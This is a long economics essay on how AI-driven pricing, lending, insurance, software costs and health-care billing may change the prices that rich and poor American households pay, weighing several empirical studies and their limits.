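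Faster repricing does not have to hurt buyers, because software that reacts quickly to rising costs can react just as quickly to falling ones if the seller wants it to. According to the San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy*, prices respond more to monetary policy in sectors where AI pricing is common. But the software may also learn not to undercut rivals. In 2024, Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported that among German petrol stations that had apparently begun using pricing software, margins rose only at those with local competitors. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests weaker competition, in a market where pricing software had a negligible effect on costs.

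With enough data, a seller can charge each buyer a different price. In theory this should often help poorer buyers, who tend to be more sensitive to price. In an experiment published in 2023, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised prices at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company. Compared with the best single price, personalised prices raised expected profits by 19%. More than 60% of customers were better off, but total consumer surplus fell because of losses among those most willing to pay. The customers were businesses, so the experiment provides little evidence about rich and poor households.

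Willingness to pay also depends on a buyer's alternatives, and poorer people can have fewer of them. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* found that the website of Staples, an office supplies chain, varied its prices by shoppers' estimated location. Shoppers close to a rival's store tended to get a discount, and the areas that got discounts had higher average incomes than those that did not. This could happen without Staples knowing anyone's income, because richer areas had more shops.

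These two cases are too narrow to settle whether poorer households pay more. They suggest that personalised prices are more likely to favour poorer buyers when they can easily go without the product, and more likely to hurt them when they need it and have nowhere else to buy it.

Buyers could also use AI shopping agents, programs that can search for and compare offers from hundreds of sellers at almost no cost. If enough people used them, sellers with high prices would lose customers and markups would fall. When a shop charges everyone the same price, even customers who never compare benefit from those who do. Personalised pricing removes that protection, because the shop can offer the discount only to customers whose agents compare prices. Poorer households would then gain only if they had agents that did not favour sellers who pay commission.

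### What price data show so far

Economists have begun to look for AI's effect in price statistics, and they disagree about whether it raises or lowers inflation. Abo-Zaid estimates that it adds 0.2 percentage points a year, but how to interpret that figure depends on how he built his index.

Abo-Zaid built an index by putting four measures on a common scale and averaging them: investment in computing equipment, software and research; the accumulated stock of such capital; data-centre construction; and AI patents. He then estimated how inflation in each quarter moved with changes in the index, and multiplied that estimate by the actual change in the index to get AI's "contribution" to inflation.

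The 0.2-point figure comes from the version of the index that includes data centres, for which data start only in 2014. Without data centres, the index goes back to 2007 and the contribution is between 0.03 and 0.06 points a year. Using patents alone gives zero, and using the capital stock alone gives more than a full point, which would make AI responsible for about half of American inflation since 2007 and is hard to believe. The index counts all investment in software, computers and research, whatever its purpose, so for most of the period it tracks digital investment in general.

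Abo-Zaid describes the results as associations, not causal effects. The confidence intervals also look too narrow, because they reflect how much the index varied from quarter to quarter but not the uncertainty in its estimated link to inflation, which is the part most open to doubt.

Part of the record rise in software prices may reflect added features. The rise added more than 0.15 percentage points to overall inflation in the year to May 2026 (O'Trakoun 2026, *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*). But the official index does not adjust software prices for quality, so a program that costs more because it now includes an AI assistant counts as a pure price rise. For a household that never uses the assistant, this is accurate.

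Abo-Zaid's second test compares 380 industries. He scored each industry's exposure to AI by how much its workers think creatively and gather, process and analyse information, using 2019 employment data. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, producer prices rose between 0.7 and 1.1 points a year faster in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, compared with earlier trends. Producer prices are what firms receive for their output, including from other firms.

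When he repeated the exercise with 2007 employment data, the difference grew to between 1.4 and 2.2 points. He takes this as a sign that the first estimate was cautious. It could also mean that the score picks out office-based industries in general, whose prices may have behaved differently after the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI.

Three other studies find the opposite. Highfill and Samuels found that in 2022 and 2023, relative to trends since 1997, output prices grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in AI-intensive industries than in others. Labour costs contributed about 1 point less to price growth in the AI-intensive industries. Capital costs, which include profits in these accounts, contributed almost 1 point more, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. If it is right, owners took much of what firms saved on labour.

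Jose Carreño of Oregon State University also finds slower price growth in American industries exposed to AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*. Business formation in those industries was about 9 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend by 2025, which suggests that competition partly explains the slower price growth. *AI and Inflation* (Swedroe, 2026) summarises a study of 24 European countries by Jakub Borowski, Jarko Fidrmuc and Krystian Jaworski. Producer price inflation was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. The effect was strongest in services and absent where few firms used AI.

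These findings have problems too. Highfill and Samuels have only two years of data on AI-intensive industries, from a period when energy and supply shortages were raising prices in much of the rest of the economy, and they make no claim about cause. A gap of 2 points a year is also far too large to be due to AI in 2022, when hardly any firm used generative AI. In Carreño's data the gap opened around 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although it has widened since. The European study compares industries by their AI use in 2024, and its result may reflect modern management, which could lead industries both to adopt AI early and to control their costs well.

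The choice of starting point probably explains part of the disagreement. Prices of goods rose sharply in 2021 and 2022 and then levelled off, while prices of services, which use more office work, rose later and for longer. Price growth in industries exposed to AI looks low in a comparison with the years before the pandemic, but high in one that starts in late 2022, when inflation in other industries was falling.

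Both results could also be true at different stages of adoption. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, separates the effect of AI on firms' costs from the effect of those costs on prices. Costs can rise at first, because firms have to reorganise and compete for scarce chips, computing power and specialists, and then fall once the new methods work. The European data, which show no effect at low adoption, fit this account.

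None of these studies measures what households at different incomes pay. Producer prices include what law firms charge companies and what software firms charge banks. A fall in those prices reaches households only to the extent that the companies and banks pass it on.

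## Finance, insurance and software

AI should cut costs early in finance, insurance and software, where most of the work is with text, numbers and code. Gindelsky and Martin's budget shares imply that a 10% fall in the price of all financial services and insurance would save the top quintile 1.1% of its spending and the bottom quintile 0.45%. But this calculation treats finance as a single product. Rich households mostly pay to have their money managed, while poorer ones pay to borrow, insure a car and move money, and AI may not make all of these cheaper.

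### How households pay for finance

Households see only a small part of what finance costs them. Bank charges and tax preparation together make up 0.24% of the American consumer price index, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). In the year to July 2026, bank charges fell by 1.4% and tax preparation and accounting fees rose by 4.1%, according to the Bureau's figures. Both figures come from small samples, but there is no sign in them yet that AI has made accountants cheaper for households.

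Poorer households pay a disproportionate share of the visible fees. The Financial Health Network's *FinHealth Spend Report 2025* counts charges for overdrafts, account maintenance, cash machines, cheque cashing, money orders, prepaid cards and transfers abroad. People with plenty of money in the bank rarely pay most of these. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that 9% of accounts paid 79% of all overdraft and bounced-payment fees. These two fees are far higher than the cost of processing a payment, so cheaper processing alone would probably not reduce them much.

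Interest is a much larger cost. A bank charges borrowers more than it pays depositors, and the difference covers its staff, its losses on bad loans and its profit. Households paid interest on non-mortgage debt at an annual rate of $592 billion in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, December 2025* (2026). That is about $4,300 per household, or 2.8% of consumer spending.

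Middle-income families are the most likely to carry credit card debt, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. Many of the poorest can't get a card, and many of the richest pay the bill in full. Poor households also pay little in car loan charges on average because few of them have a car loan, but those who do often pay high rates. In 2016 the second-poorest tenth of households paid an average of $62 in vehicle finance charges, according to FRED data, while the richest tenth paid $419. The fifth tenth, just below the middle, paid $319 in 2024, up from $168 in 2020.

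Rich households pay most fund and advice fees, which come out of their returns. The Federal Reserve's wealth accounts show that the richest tenth of households hold close to 90% of all shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half hold about 1%. The average annual charge on American equity mutual funds has already fallen from 1.04% of assets in 1996 to 0.40% in 2024, according to the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade body. On a $100,000 holding, that saves $640 a year.

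Shops build payment costs into their prices, where customers don't see them. When a customer pays by credit card, the shop pays a "swipe fee", part of which comes back to the cardholder as rewards. American Express took more than $24 billion in swipe fees in 2018 and spent almost $10 billion on rewards, according to Brookings' *How credit card companies reward the rich*. If these fees raise all shop prices by 1.5%, a household that spends $10,000 a year in cash pays about $150 extra and gets nothing back. One that spends $50,000 on a card with 2% rewards pays about $750 extra and gets $1,000 back.

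Agarwal, Presbitero and colleagues (2023), in *Who Pays For Your Rewards?*, compared credit cards with and without rewards and found that financially sophisticated cardholders profit at the expense of naive ones at every level of income. When banks raised the credit limits on reward cards, naive customers spent more and carried larger unpaid balances. They also split repayments among their cards in a way that cost them extra interest. *Who Pays For Your Rewards?* estimates that, across the country, about $15 billion a year moves from poorer to richer areas and from less to more educated ones. Cheaper payment processing would leave most of this transfer in place, because it comes from rewards and interest. An AI tool that told people which card to pay off first might do more to reduce it.

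Insurance is the largest financial cost that most households see. The average household spent $1,993 on vehicle insurance in 2024, or 2.5% of its total spending, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A rich family's car costs more to insure than a poor family's, but not ten times more, so premiums rise less with income than total spending does. Among households with cars, insurance therefore probably takes a larger share of poor budgets than of rich ones.

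### What half a percentage point is worth

If AI lets an adviser cut the annual fee from 1% of a client's investments to 0.5%, a household with $500,000 invested saves $2,500 a year, about 1.6% of what the average top-quintile household spends. A household with no investments saves nothing. If the first household leaves the savings invested and its return after fees rises from 5% to 5.5% a year, after 20 years it has about $132,000 more than it would have under the old fee.

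Most savers are in between. The table applies the same cut to the median retirement account in each age group in the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, counting only families that have one (just over half).

| Age | Median retirement account | Saving from a half-point cut, a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | $18,880 | $94 |
| 35–44 | $45,000 | $225 |
| 45–54 | $115,000 | $575 |
| 55–64 | $185,000 | $925 |
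| 65–74 | $200,000 | $1,000 |

The table overstates what many of these families would save, because they pay fund charges but no adviser, and the average fund charge is already below half a percentage point. It does show that a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same income could gain very different amounts this year. However, the younger one would benefit from lower fees for longer.

Technology has not always made finance cheaper. In 2015 the economist Thomas Philippon estimated that for some 130 years the American financial industry had charged about 2% a year on the assets it handled, despite the arrival of telephones and computers. Fund charges fell mainly because investors moved to cheap index funds and sellers competed for them. Advisers will probably pass on their savings from AI only if they face similar competition.

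### Small accounts and small loans

A 1% fee brings in $5,000 a year from a $500,000 account but only $100 from a $10,000 one. Opening the account, checking the client's identity and rebalancing the portfolio take about as much work for the small account as for the large one, as InvestmentNews' *Wealth management’s overlooked client base* explains. The smallest account worth serving is therefore:

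minimum account = yearly cost of serving a client ÷ fee rate

If an adviser spends $1,500 a year on each client and charges 1% of assets, an account must hold at least $150,000 to cover that cost. If AI cuts the cost to $350, the minimum falls to $35,000, and many middle-income savers become profitable to serve, though the very poorest do not. An automated service that Robinhood launched in 2025 charges 0.25% a year, up to a cap, according to Wealth Solutions Report's *Wealthtech Is Opening Doors for Advisors to Serve the Mass Affluent* (2025). On a $500 account, that fee is $1.25 a year.

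The same arithmetic applies more strongly to loans. Suppose a one-year loan costs $60 to process and service, whatever its size. That adds 12 percentage points to the interest rate on a $500 loan but only 0.6 points on a $10,000 loan. If AI cuts the cost to $15, the small loan can become 9 points cheaper and the large one less than half a point cheaper. Lisa Chen and Gregory Elliehausen of the Federal Reserve estimated that American consumer finance companies in 2015 needed a loan to be about $2,500 to break even at a rate of 36%. Lower processing costs would reduce that minimum, and the people who want smaller loans are mostly poorer, but bad debts would still keep many small loans expensive.

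### What happened when advice became automated

The best evidence comes from robo-advisers, which choose and manage investments by algorithm. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) studies Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser that cut its account minimum from $5,000 to $500 in 2015. Households in the second and third fifths of the American wealth distribution, with between about $1,000 and $42,000, made up about 15% of its clients before the cut, and their share rose by 16 percentage points afterwards. The number of clients from the top two-fifths did not jump in the same way, and participation by the poorest fifth did not change.

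Before the cut, many of the less wealthy clients had invested exactly $5,000, which suggests that the minimum had kept others from investing. Afterwards this clustering disappeared, and most new middle-wealth clients put in less than $5,000. According to the Brandes Center's summary of the research, *Robo Advisors*, new clients were half as wealthy as existing ones and earned $40,000 a year less.

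Reher and Sokolinski then used a model of lifetime saving to estimate how much the new clients gained. The gain was equivalent to 0.8% more consumption over their lives, with 1.7% for those over 55 and 0.6% for those under 35. Many younger clients would soon have saved $5,000 anyway. Most of the gain came from better diversification and holding a wider range of assets than people choose for themselves. The comparison is with people who manage their own investments, so it does not show that robo-advisers do better than human advisers.

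The first-order rule would not count these gains, because the clients had not paid for advice before. The gains are modest, though, and went to people who already had some savings and an interest in investing. Another caveat is that Wealthfront supplied the data. Automated advice seems to have extended the benefits of wealth management from the top of the distribution to the middle, but the poorest fifth would need spare money to use it.

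### Lending by algorithm

An algorithm can make lending cheaper by processing applications faster, and it can also change who gets a loan. The clearest figures by income come from Upstart, an American online lender whose model uses factors such as education and work history as well as credit records. In a comparison published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2019, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates that were 16% lower on average. It approved about twice as many applicants with middling credit scores of 620 to 660, and 32% more of those under 25.

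Approvals rose by 13% for applicants with incomes below $50,000, about half the increase for applicants overall. The company supplied the figures, which compare two models' decisions rather than following borrowers over time, so they don't show how many of the extra loans were repaid.

Lenders may also keep the saving. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams studied an American car lender that randomly assigned applications to human staff or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans had 6.8% fewer defaults and made 10.2% more profit. Fewer defaults help borrowers too, but the higher profit means the lender did not pass the whole gain on through lower rates.

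Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in 2021 that American credit scores predict default 5–10% less accurately for lower-income families and minority borrowers, mainly because their credit files contain less information. A more sophisticated model does little to fix this if it uses the same files. New kinds of data, such as rent payments or bank transactions, might help more.

### Why better prediction creates losers in insurance

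AI can lower premiums for everyone by making insurance cheaper to run. Suppose running costs take up 25% of each premium. If AI cuts those costs by a fifth and the insurer passes on the whole saving, premiums fall by 5%, or about $100 a year on the average household's vehicle insurance.

Better risk prediction can shift premiums between customers without lowering the average. Suppose that half of an insurer's drivers cost it $800 a year in claims and the other half $1,600, but it can't tell them apart. Leaving aside running costs, it has to charge everyone $1,200 to break even. If a rival builds a model that identifies the safer drivers, it can win them over by charging $800. The first insurer is left with the costlier drivers and has to charge them $1,600. The safer drivers save $400 each and the others pay $400 more, so the average premium is still $1,200.

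Whether AI pricing of car insurance favours rich or poor households depends on which drivers the model rates as risky. A 2007 Federal Trade Commission study found that credit records predict claims, and that using them lowered predicted premiums for 59% of drivers and raised them for 41%. Average predicted risk rose by 10% for Black drivers and 4.2% for Hispanic drivers. The study did not rank households by income, but people with poor credit records tend to have lower incomes, so poorer drivers probably lost on average. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not let car insurers use credit scores.

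Prediction can lower the total cost of claims if it changes how people behave. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American insurer that offered discounts to drivers who let it monitor their driving, and found that these drivers became about 30% safer while monitored. A careful driver in a poor neighbourhood could also gain, because the insurer no longer has to judge her by her address.

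Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) used American mortgage data to compare a traditional statistical model for predicting default with a machine-learning model. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from the machine-learning model. The interest rates it implied also varied more between borrowers, even within the same racial or ethnic group.

Actual premiums have moved for other reasons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that car insurance cost 4.5% less in July 2026 than a year earlier, while home and renters' insurance cost 4.8% more. Car insurance had risen more than 20% in the year to April 2024, as insurers caught up with the cost of cars and repairs, so the recent fall looks more like a correction than a saving from AI. It still saves the average household about 0.1% of its spending. American law stops most health insurers from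 charging sick people more, so these arguments apply mainly to car, home and life insurance.

### Three ways of paying for software

Households buy very little software directly. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) reports that in 2024 the average household spent $27.52 on software, $3.48 on apps and $3.75 on portable memory such as flash drives, which together make up about 0.04% of its spending. If AI halved these prices, the average household would save about $17 a year. Even if the richest households spent 0.1% of their budgets on these items and the poorest spent nothing, the halving would favour the rich by only 0.05% of their spending.

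The national accounts give a much larger figure, with almost $95 billion of consumer spending on software and related services in 2017, or more than $700 per household. This figure is based on what companies report selling to individuals, so it may include programs that people buy for work. Surveys may also miss small subscriptions that households forget to report. Direct purchases of software are a minor item on either measure, but on the larger one, a 10% change in software prices would affect a household about as much as a 10% change in electricity prices.

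Advertising pays for much of the software people use most, such as search engines, email and social networks. These services are already free to users, so lower running costs lead to better service or more profit for the owner rather than lower prices. American companies spent about $259 billion on internet advertising in 2024, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, or roughly $1,900 per household. To the extent that advertisers recover this money through their prices, households pay for free software whether they use it or not. Advertising may come to fund free AI assistants too.

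The largest saving could come from software that firms buy. Suppose software makes up 2% of the cost of everything households consume, and AI makes it 20% cheaper. If firms pass on the saving, all prices fall by 0.4%. The average household in the bottom quintile then saves about $150 a year and the average household in the top quintile about $640, which is the same share of their spending. In practice the rich would save a slightly larger share, since Arvai and Mann found that their baskets are more digital-intensive.

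### Software prices in 2025 and 2026

In the consumer spending index, the price of consumer software and accessories fell by an average of 5.3% a year for 25 years, then rose by about a fifth in the four months from November 2025 to March 2026. *What the rise in flash drives tells us about inflation (and AI)* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the official 12-month increase reached a record 14.5% in May. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was 21.2% in July, and prices then fell by 2.2% in August, rose slightly in September and fell by 1.5% in October.

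Some of the rise comes from storage products such as flash drives, which are in the same category as software. Data centres' demand for memory chips helped push up the average price of 20 best-selling flash drives by about 70% after November 2025. Barbarino and colleagues estimate that storage products account for between a tenth and a quarter of the category's increase up to March. Rugaber (2026), in *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat*, reports that Apple also blamed data centres' demand for memory when it raised laptop and iPad prices by about 15% to 25% in June 2026, but the category does not include those products.

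Software companies have also cited AI as a reason for raising prices. In January 2025 Microsoft raised the US price of its individual Office subscription from $70 to $100 a year, its first such increase in over a decade, and pointed to new features, including its AI assistant, Copilot. Existing subscribers could switch to a cheaper plan without Copilot. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft that October, alleging that it had not told roughly 2.7 million customers about this plan. An AI feature, unlike a spelling checker, costs its seller money each time someone uses it. A flat subscription has to cover the heaviest users, so people who never use the feature help to pay for those who do.

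Some of the price increase may reflect better software, which the official index does not account for. Barbarino and colleagues found an average improvement of 39.4% over the period in 117 comparisons between successive AI models on benchmark tests. If a quarter of that improvement reached consumer software, and flash drives are left out, the annual rate of increase up to March falls from 73% to 22%. If half did, it falls to about 1%. Nobody knows the right fraction, since a model's score on a mathematics test is weak evidence of how much a household's spreadsheet has improved.

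On the survey's figures, a 21% increase costs the average household only about $7 a year. Costs that reach households through other firms could matter more. Barbarino and colleagues report that the prices firms charge for data processing and hosting have risen by 1.9% a year since the pandemic, about a percentage point faster than before it, and that AI work is competing with ordinary computing for space in data centres. If shops, banks and insurers pass these costs on, the effect is the opposite of the saving described above, and it raises the cost of rich and poor households' baskets by nearly the same proportion.

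## Health care

American patients pay only about a ninth of the country's medical bills directly, so most of any saving from AI reaches other payers first. The United States spent $5.3 trillion on health care in 2024, or $15,474 per person. The *NHE Fact Sheet* from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services attributes 31% of this to private insurance, 21% to Medicare, 18% to Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes) and 11% to out-of-pocket payments. Smaller programmes, public health work and investment make up the rest.

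When CMS sorts the same spending by who finances it, the federal government accounts for 31%, households for 28%, private businesses for 18%, and state and local governments for 16%. Households' share is far above 11% because it includes premiums and the payroll taxes that fund part of Medicare. According to Healthcare Dive, households paid $1.5 trillion in 2024 and private businesses $967 billion, mostly for their workers' insurance.

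The share of the cost that patients pay directly also varies by service. In 2023, patients paid 2.5% of the cost of hospital care, 7.5% of the cost of doctors and clinics, and 39% of the cost of dentistry, based on figures in *National Health Expenditures by Type and Payer, 2023* (2026) from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. If AI made all three 10% cheaper, patients would notice the lower prices mainly when paying for dental care.

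### Counting what others pay

Household surveys leave out third-party payments, which are largest for old and poor people. The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF 2026) reports that spending per enrollee in 2024 was $8,000 in employer plans, $11,050 in Medicaid and $16,779 in Medicare. CMS puts 2020 spending at $22,356 per person over 65, $9,154 per working-age adult and $4,217 per child.

No official source divides these payments by household income, but the examples in the table show how much they matter. The table assumes plausible household budgets and adds the averages above. It also assumes the employer pays three-quarters of the cost of a family's insurance, and it subtracts the retired person's premiums from Medicare's spending.

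| Household | Own spending | Of which health care | Paid by others | Health share, own spending only | Health share, counting all payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult on Medicaid | $25,000 | $500 | $11,050 | 2% | 32% |
| Retired person on Medicare | $50,000 | $7,000 | $14,700 | 14% | 34% |
| Middle-income family of three, employer insurance | $75,000 | $7,000 | $18,000 | 9% | 27% |
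| High-income family of three, employer insurance | $130,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 | 8% | 19% |

In the surveys, health care is a mild necessity, taking a slightly larger share of spending in poor households than in rich ones. Counting payments by government and employers makes the difference much larger, because Medicaid payments are large relative to poor households' budgets and employers pay similar premiums for clerks and executives. By that measure, a fall in the cost of care would appear to benefit poor households much more than rich ones, relative to their total consumption.

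The average in the Medicaid row is too high for a typical young adult because it includes disabled people and nursing-home residents. A dollar of Medicaid spending may also be worth less than a dollar to the patient. Using a lottery for Medicaid places in Oregon, Amy Finkelstein, Nathaniel Hendren and Erzo Luttmer estimated in 2019 that low-income uninsured adults valued the insurance at between 50 cents and $1.20 for each dollar it cost to provide. A patient gains from a cheaper operation only if the saving leads to lower payments or better care.

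### Where a saved dollar goes

Suppose AI cuts the cost of treating a patient by $1. If the price of the treatment stays the same, the hospital or practice keeps the dollar whether the patient is rich or poor. Its owners may take the dollar as profit, or its staff may ask for a share. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 65% of doctors used AI daily or weekly, and some thought they should earn more if it made them more efficient. The table shows what happens if the price falls by $1.

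| Patient | Who gains when the price falls by $1 |
|---|---|
| Uninsured | The patient, if he or she pays the bill in full |
| Worker with employer insurance | Patient about 15 cents; insurer or employer about 85 cents, which may later reach premiums and wages |
| Medicare, visit to a doctor | Patient 20 cents; all enrollees 20 cents through premiums; taxpayers 60 cents |
| Medicaid | Federal and state taxpayers, almost the whole dollar |

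About 8% of Americans had no insurance in 2024, according to USAFacts' *Healthcare Affordability*. They have the most to gain from a price cut, but nobody negotiates prices for them. Many can't pay a hospital bill, and the hospital writes off most of it, so a smaller bill reduces their debt. They benefit more tangibly from lower prices for services that people shop around for and pay for in cash, such as dental work, glasses and some tests.

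For insured workers, the price depends on a contract between the provider and the insurer, so a saving has to wait until they renegotiate. Large employers often pay claims themselves and use the insurer only as an administrator, so they receive the saving as soon as the price falls. When the insurer pays the claims, federal law limits how much it can keep, because it must spend at least 85% of large employers' premiums on care and quality improvement or refund the difference.

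Economists generally think workers eventually bear most of the cost of their insurance through lower pay. Katherine Baicker and Amitabh Chandra estimated in 2006 that a 10% rise in premiums cut insured workers' wages by 2.3%. More recently, Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues used hospital mergers, which raise prices for reasons unrelated to local employers, and found that a 1% rise in health care prices cut payroll and employment at firms outside the health sector by about 0.4%. The job losses fell on people earning between $20,000 and $100,000. If the effect works in reverse, cheaper care would help middle earners most, partly by increasing employment.

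A given saving on premiums is also a larger share of pay for lower-paid workers. The average family premium was about $27,000 in 2025, according to KFF. If AI cut it by 3% and employers passed on the whole saving as wages, each worker with family cover would gain about $810 before tax. That is 2% of a $40,000 salary and 0.4% of a $200,000 one. But many low-paid workers have no employer insurance and would gain nothing this way.

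In Medicare, the government sets the prices. Patients usually pay 20% of a doctor's fee, and their premiums cover about a quarter of the rest, so a $1 price cut saves patients 20 cents directly, reduces premiums by about 20 cents in total and saves the government about 60 cents. If the patient has supplementary insurance, the insurer gets the patient's direct saving. Hospital patients pay a fixed deductible instead, so a cheaper stay saves them nothing and the benefit goes to the fund that payroll taxes finance. More than half of enrollees are in private Medicare Advantage plans, which receive a fixed sum per member and may turn a saving into extra benefits or profit.

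Medicare already has two ways to pay less when work gets faster. Each year, it reduces the increase in hospital payments by the ten-year average growth of productivity across the private economy. If AI raised productivity elsewhere, hospitals would receive less even if their own costs had not changed. In 2026 Medicare also cut the value it assigns to doctors' work by 2.5% for services that it does not price by time, because it assumes doctors become quicker at them. The law requires Medicare to spread most such savings over its other fees, so they go more to other doctors than to taxpayers.

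Medicaid patients pay little or nothing, so cheaper care hardly changes their budgets. They could still gain if AI lowers a provider's costs, even if the provider keeps the saving. If a visit costs a practice $80 and Medicaid pays $70, the practice loses $10 a visit and may refuse new Medicaid patients. If AI cuts the cost to $65, the practice earns $5 a visit and has a reason to accept them, so poor households can see a doctor even though no price has fallen.

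People who buy subsidised insurance on the public marketplaces are in a similar position, because their own contribution depends mainly on their income, so lower premiums mostly reduce the government's subsidy. Policy can change what they pay far more than AI has so far. USAFacts reports that the average monthly premium on Healthcare.gov, after subsidies, rose from $85 in 2025 to $137 in 2026 when enhanced subsidies expired, or $624 more a year.

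### How much AI could save

In the best-known early estimate, from 2023, Nikhil Sahni, George Stern, Rodney Zemmel and David Cutler calculated that wider use of the AI then available could cut American health spending by 5–10% within five years, or $200–360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. The estimate covered both clinical and administrative work and assumed that organisations would redesign jobs around the technology. It is out of date because AI can now do far more and the savings they described have not appeared in total spending.

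Administration still looks like the easiest place for AI to cut costs. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of insurers, hospitals, technology firms and officials, puts American administrative waste at about $350 billion a year. Of this, $266 billion comes from complexity, such as different billing rules for each insurer, and the rest from fraud and abuse. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total for all administrative work, including the useful part, at more than $1 trillion a year.

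If AI removed a third of the waste from complexity, it would save about $89 billion a year, or 1.7% of health spending. That is roughly $650 per household, of which about $70 would be out-of-pocket payments if the saving spread evenly. Health spending grew by 7.2%, or about $356 billion, in 2024, so removing all $350 billion of waste would offset about one year's growth.

Some administrative work exists because insurers and providers are opponents. Insurers require prior authorisation, or approval in advance, for many treatments. Each request costs the insurer $40–50 and the provider $20–30, the Peterson institute reports. Four large insurers between them require approval for more than 5,000 procedures, but all four require it for only 3% of these. AI can fill in the forms and write appeals for hospitals, and sort and review requests for insurers.

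AI lowers each side's cost per message, but the number of messages can rise. If AI halved the cost of a request and both sides sent twice as many, the total cost would not change. Workshop participants described "bot wars" of automated replies, and the institute found no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost per claim once the price of the AI is included. Better-written requests could also win more approvals. Prior authorisation reduces medical and drug spending by up to 5%, so weakening it could raise spending by more than the savings on paperwork. The additional care might be care patients need, or it might be of little use.

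A more promising approach is to settle the request during the visit, before any dispute begins. Optum Rx, a pharmacy benefit manager, reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information in a pilot at Cleveland Clinic. These are the company's own figures, and they cover one narrow use.

### What AI has done to medical bills

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, are the most widely used of these tools, but they have saved little time. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, November 2026) summarises a study in which scribes modestly cut the median time spent on notes but made the notes longer. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study by Lukac and colleagues that compared two scribes with ordinary note-taking. The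 effects on time were mixed. Doctors felt somewhat less burnt out, but both scribes made clinically significant errors.

The Peterson institute puts the time saving at about two hours per doctor per year. Even at $200 an hour, that is worth $400 a year, while *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* puts subscriptions at $99 to more than $600 a month. Employers may still pay to keep tired doctors from leaving. Otherwise they have to cover the cost by seeing more patients or billing more for each one.

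Fuller notes make it easier to justify a higher bill. American doctors bill office visits at one of several levels of complexity, and hospitals receive more for patients with recorded complications. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, measured how each doctor's billing changed after adopting an AI scribe at the University of California San Francisco. They compared 698 adopters with 867 non-adopters, using 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025.

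Doctors who adopted an AI scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units a week (the points Medicare uses to price doctors' work), worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. Insurers did not reject more of their claims. Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, while billing per visit rose by only 0.04 units. The data imply that each doctor had seven to ten visits a week, so higher billing per visit probably explains less than a quarter of the gain, and most of it was payment for more care. But the doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed from the others in ways the study could not measure.

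Companies that sell scribes report larger figures. The Peterson institute cites a hospital group whose revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month after it adopted one, about four times the San Francisco figure. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, list others, including an 11% rise in billed work at Riverside Health in Virginia. They point out that busy doctors often leave real conditions out of their notes, so higher billing is not necessarily false, though the households that pay the bills still pay more.

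In March 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, an insurers' group, estimated in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* that AI-assisted hospital coding may have added $663 million to inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion to outpatient spending. One sign was a rise in recorded anaemia after childbirth without the expected rise in treatment. A second analysis by the association put the extra cost to its member plans at $942 million between 2023 and 2025. The website Bot Mutiny (2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software can identify from a single laboratory value.

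These sums are small beside total spending. The March estimate covers three years, so it comes to about $0.8 billion a year, or 0.05% of what private insurers spent in 2024. But Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* found that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and attributed a fifth of the rise to heavier coding without more care. By that estimate, heavier coding raised inpatient costs per member by 1.8% in one year, a much larger effect, though it includes coding by people as well as by AI.

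The American Hospital Association calls the insurers' claim unsubstantiated, and a hospital-side expert quoted by HFMA (2026) attributes the rise in coding to more accurate records. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the companies that make the tools blame the billing system instead. Digital Health Insights notes that the insurers' evidence is not definitive, because it shows only that coding rose while hospitals were adopting AI. The argument also helps insurers when they negotiate fees. Still, Axios reported that insurers and providers in the Peterson group agreed that billing had become heavier.

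AI has probably raised American medical bills slightly so far. The accounting firm PwC expects medical costs in employer plans to rise by 9% in 2027 and names AI scribes and billing software among the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). If AI caused half a percentage point of that increase, it would add about $135 to a family premium of $27,000.

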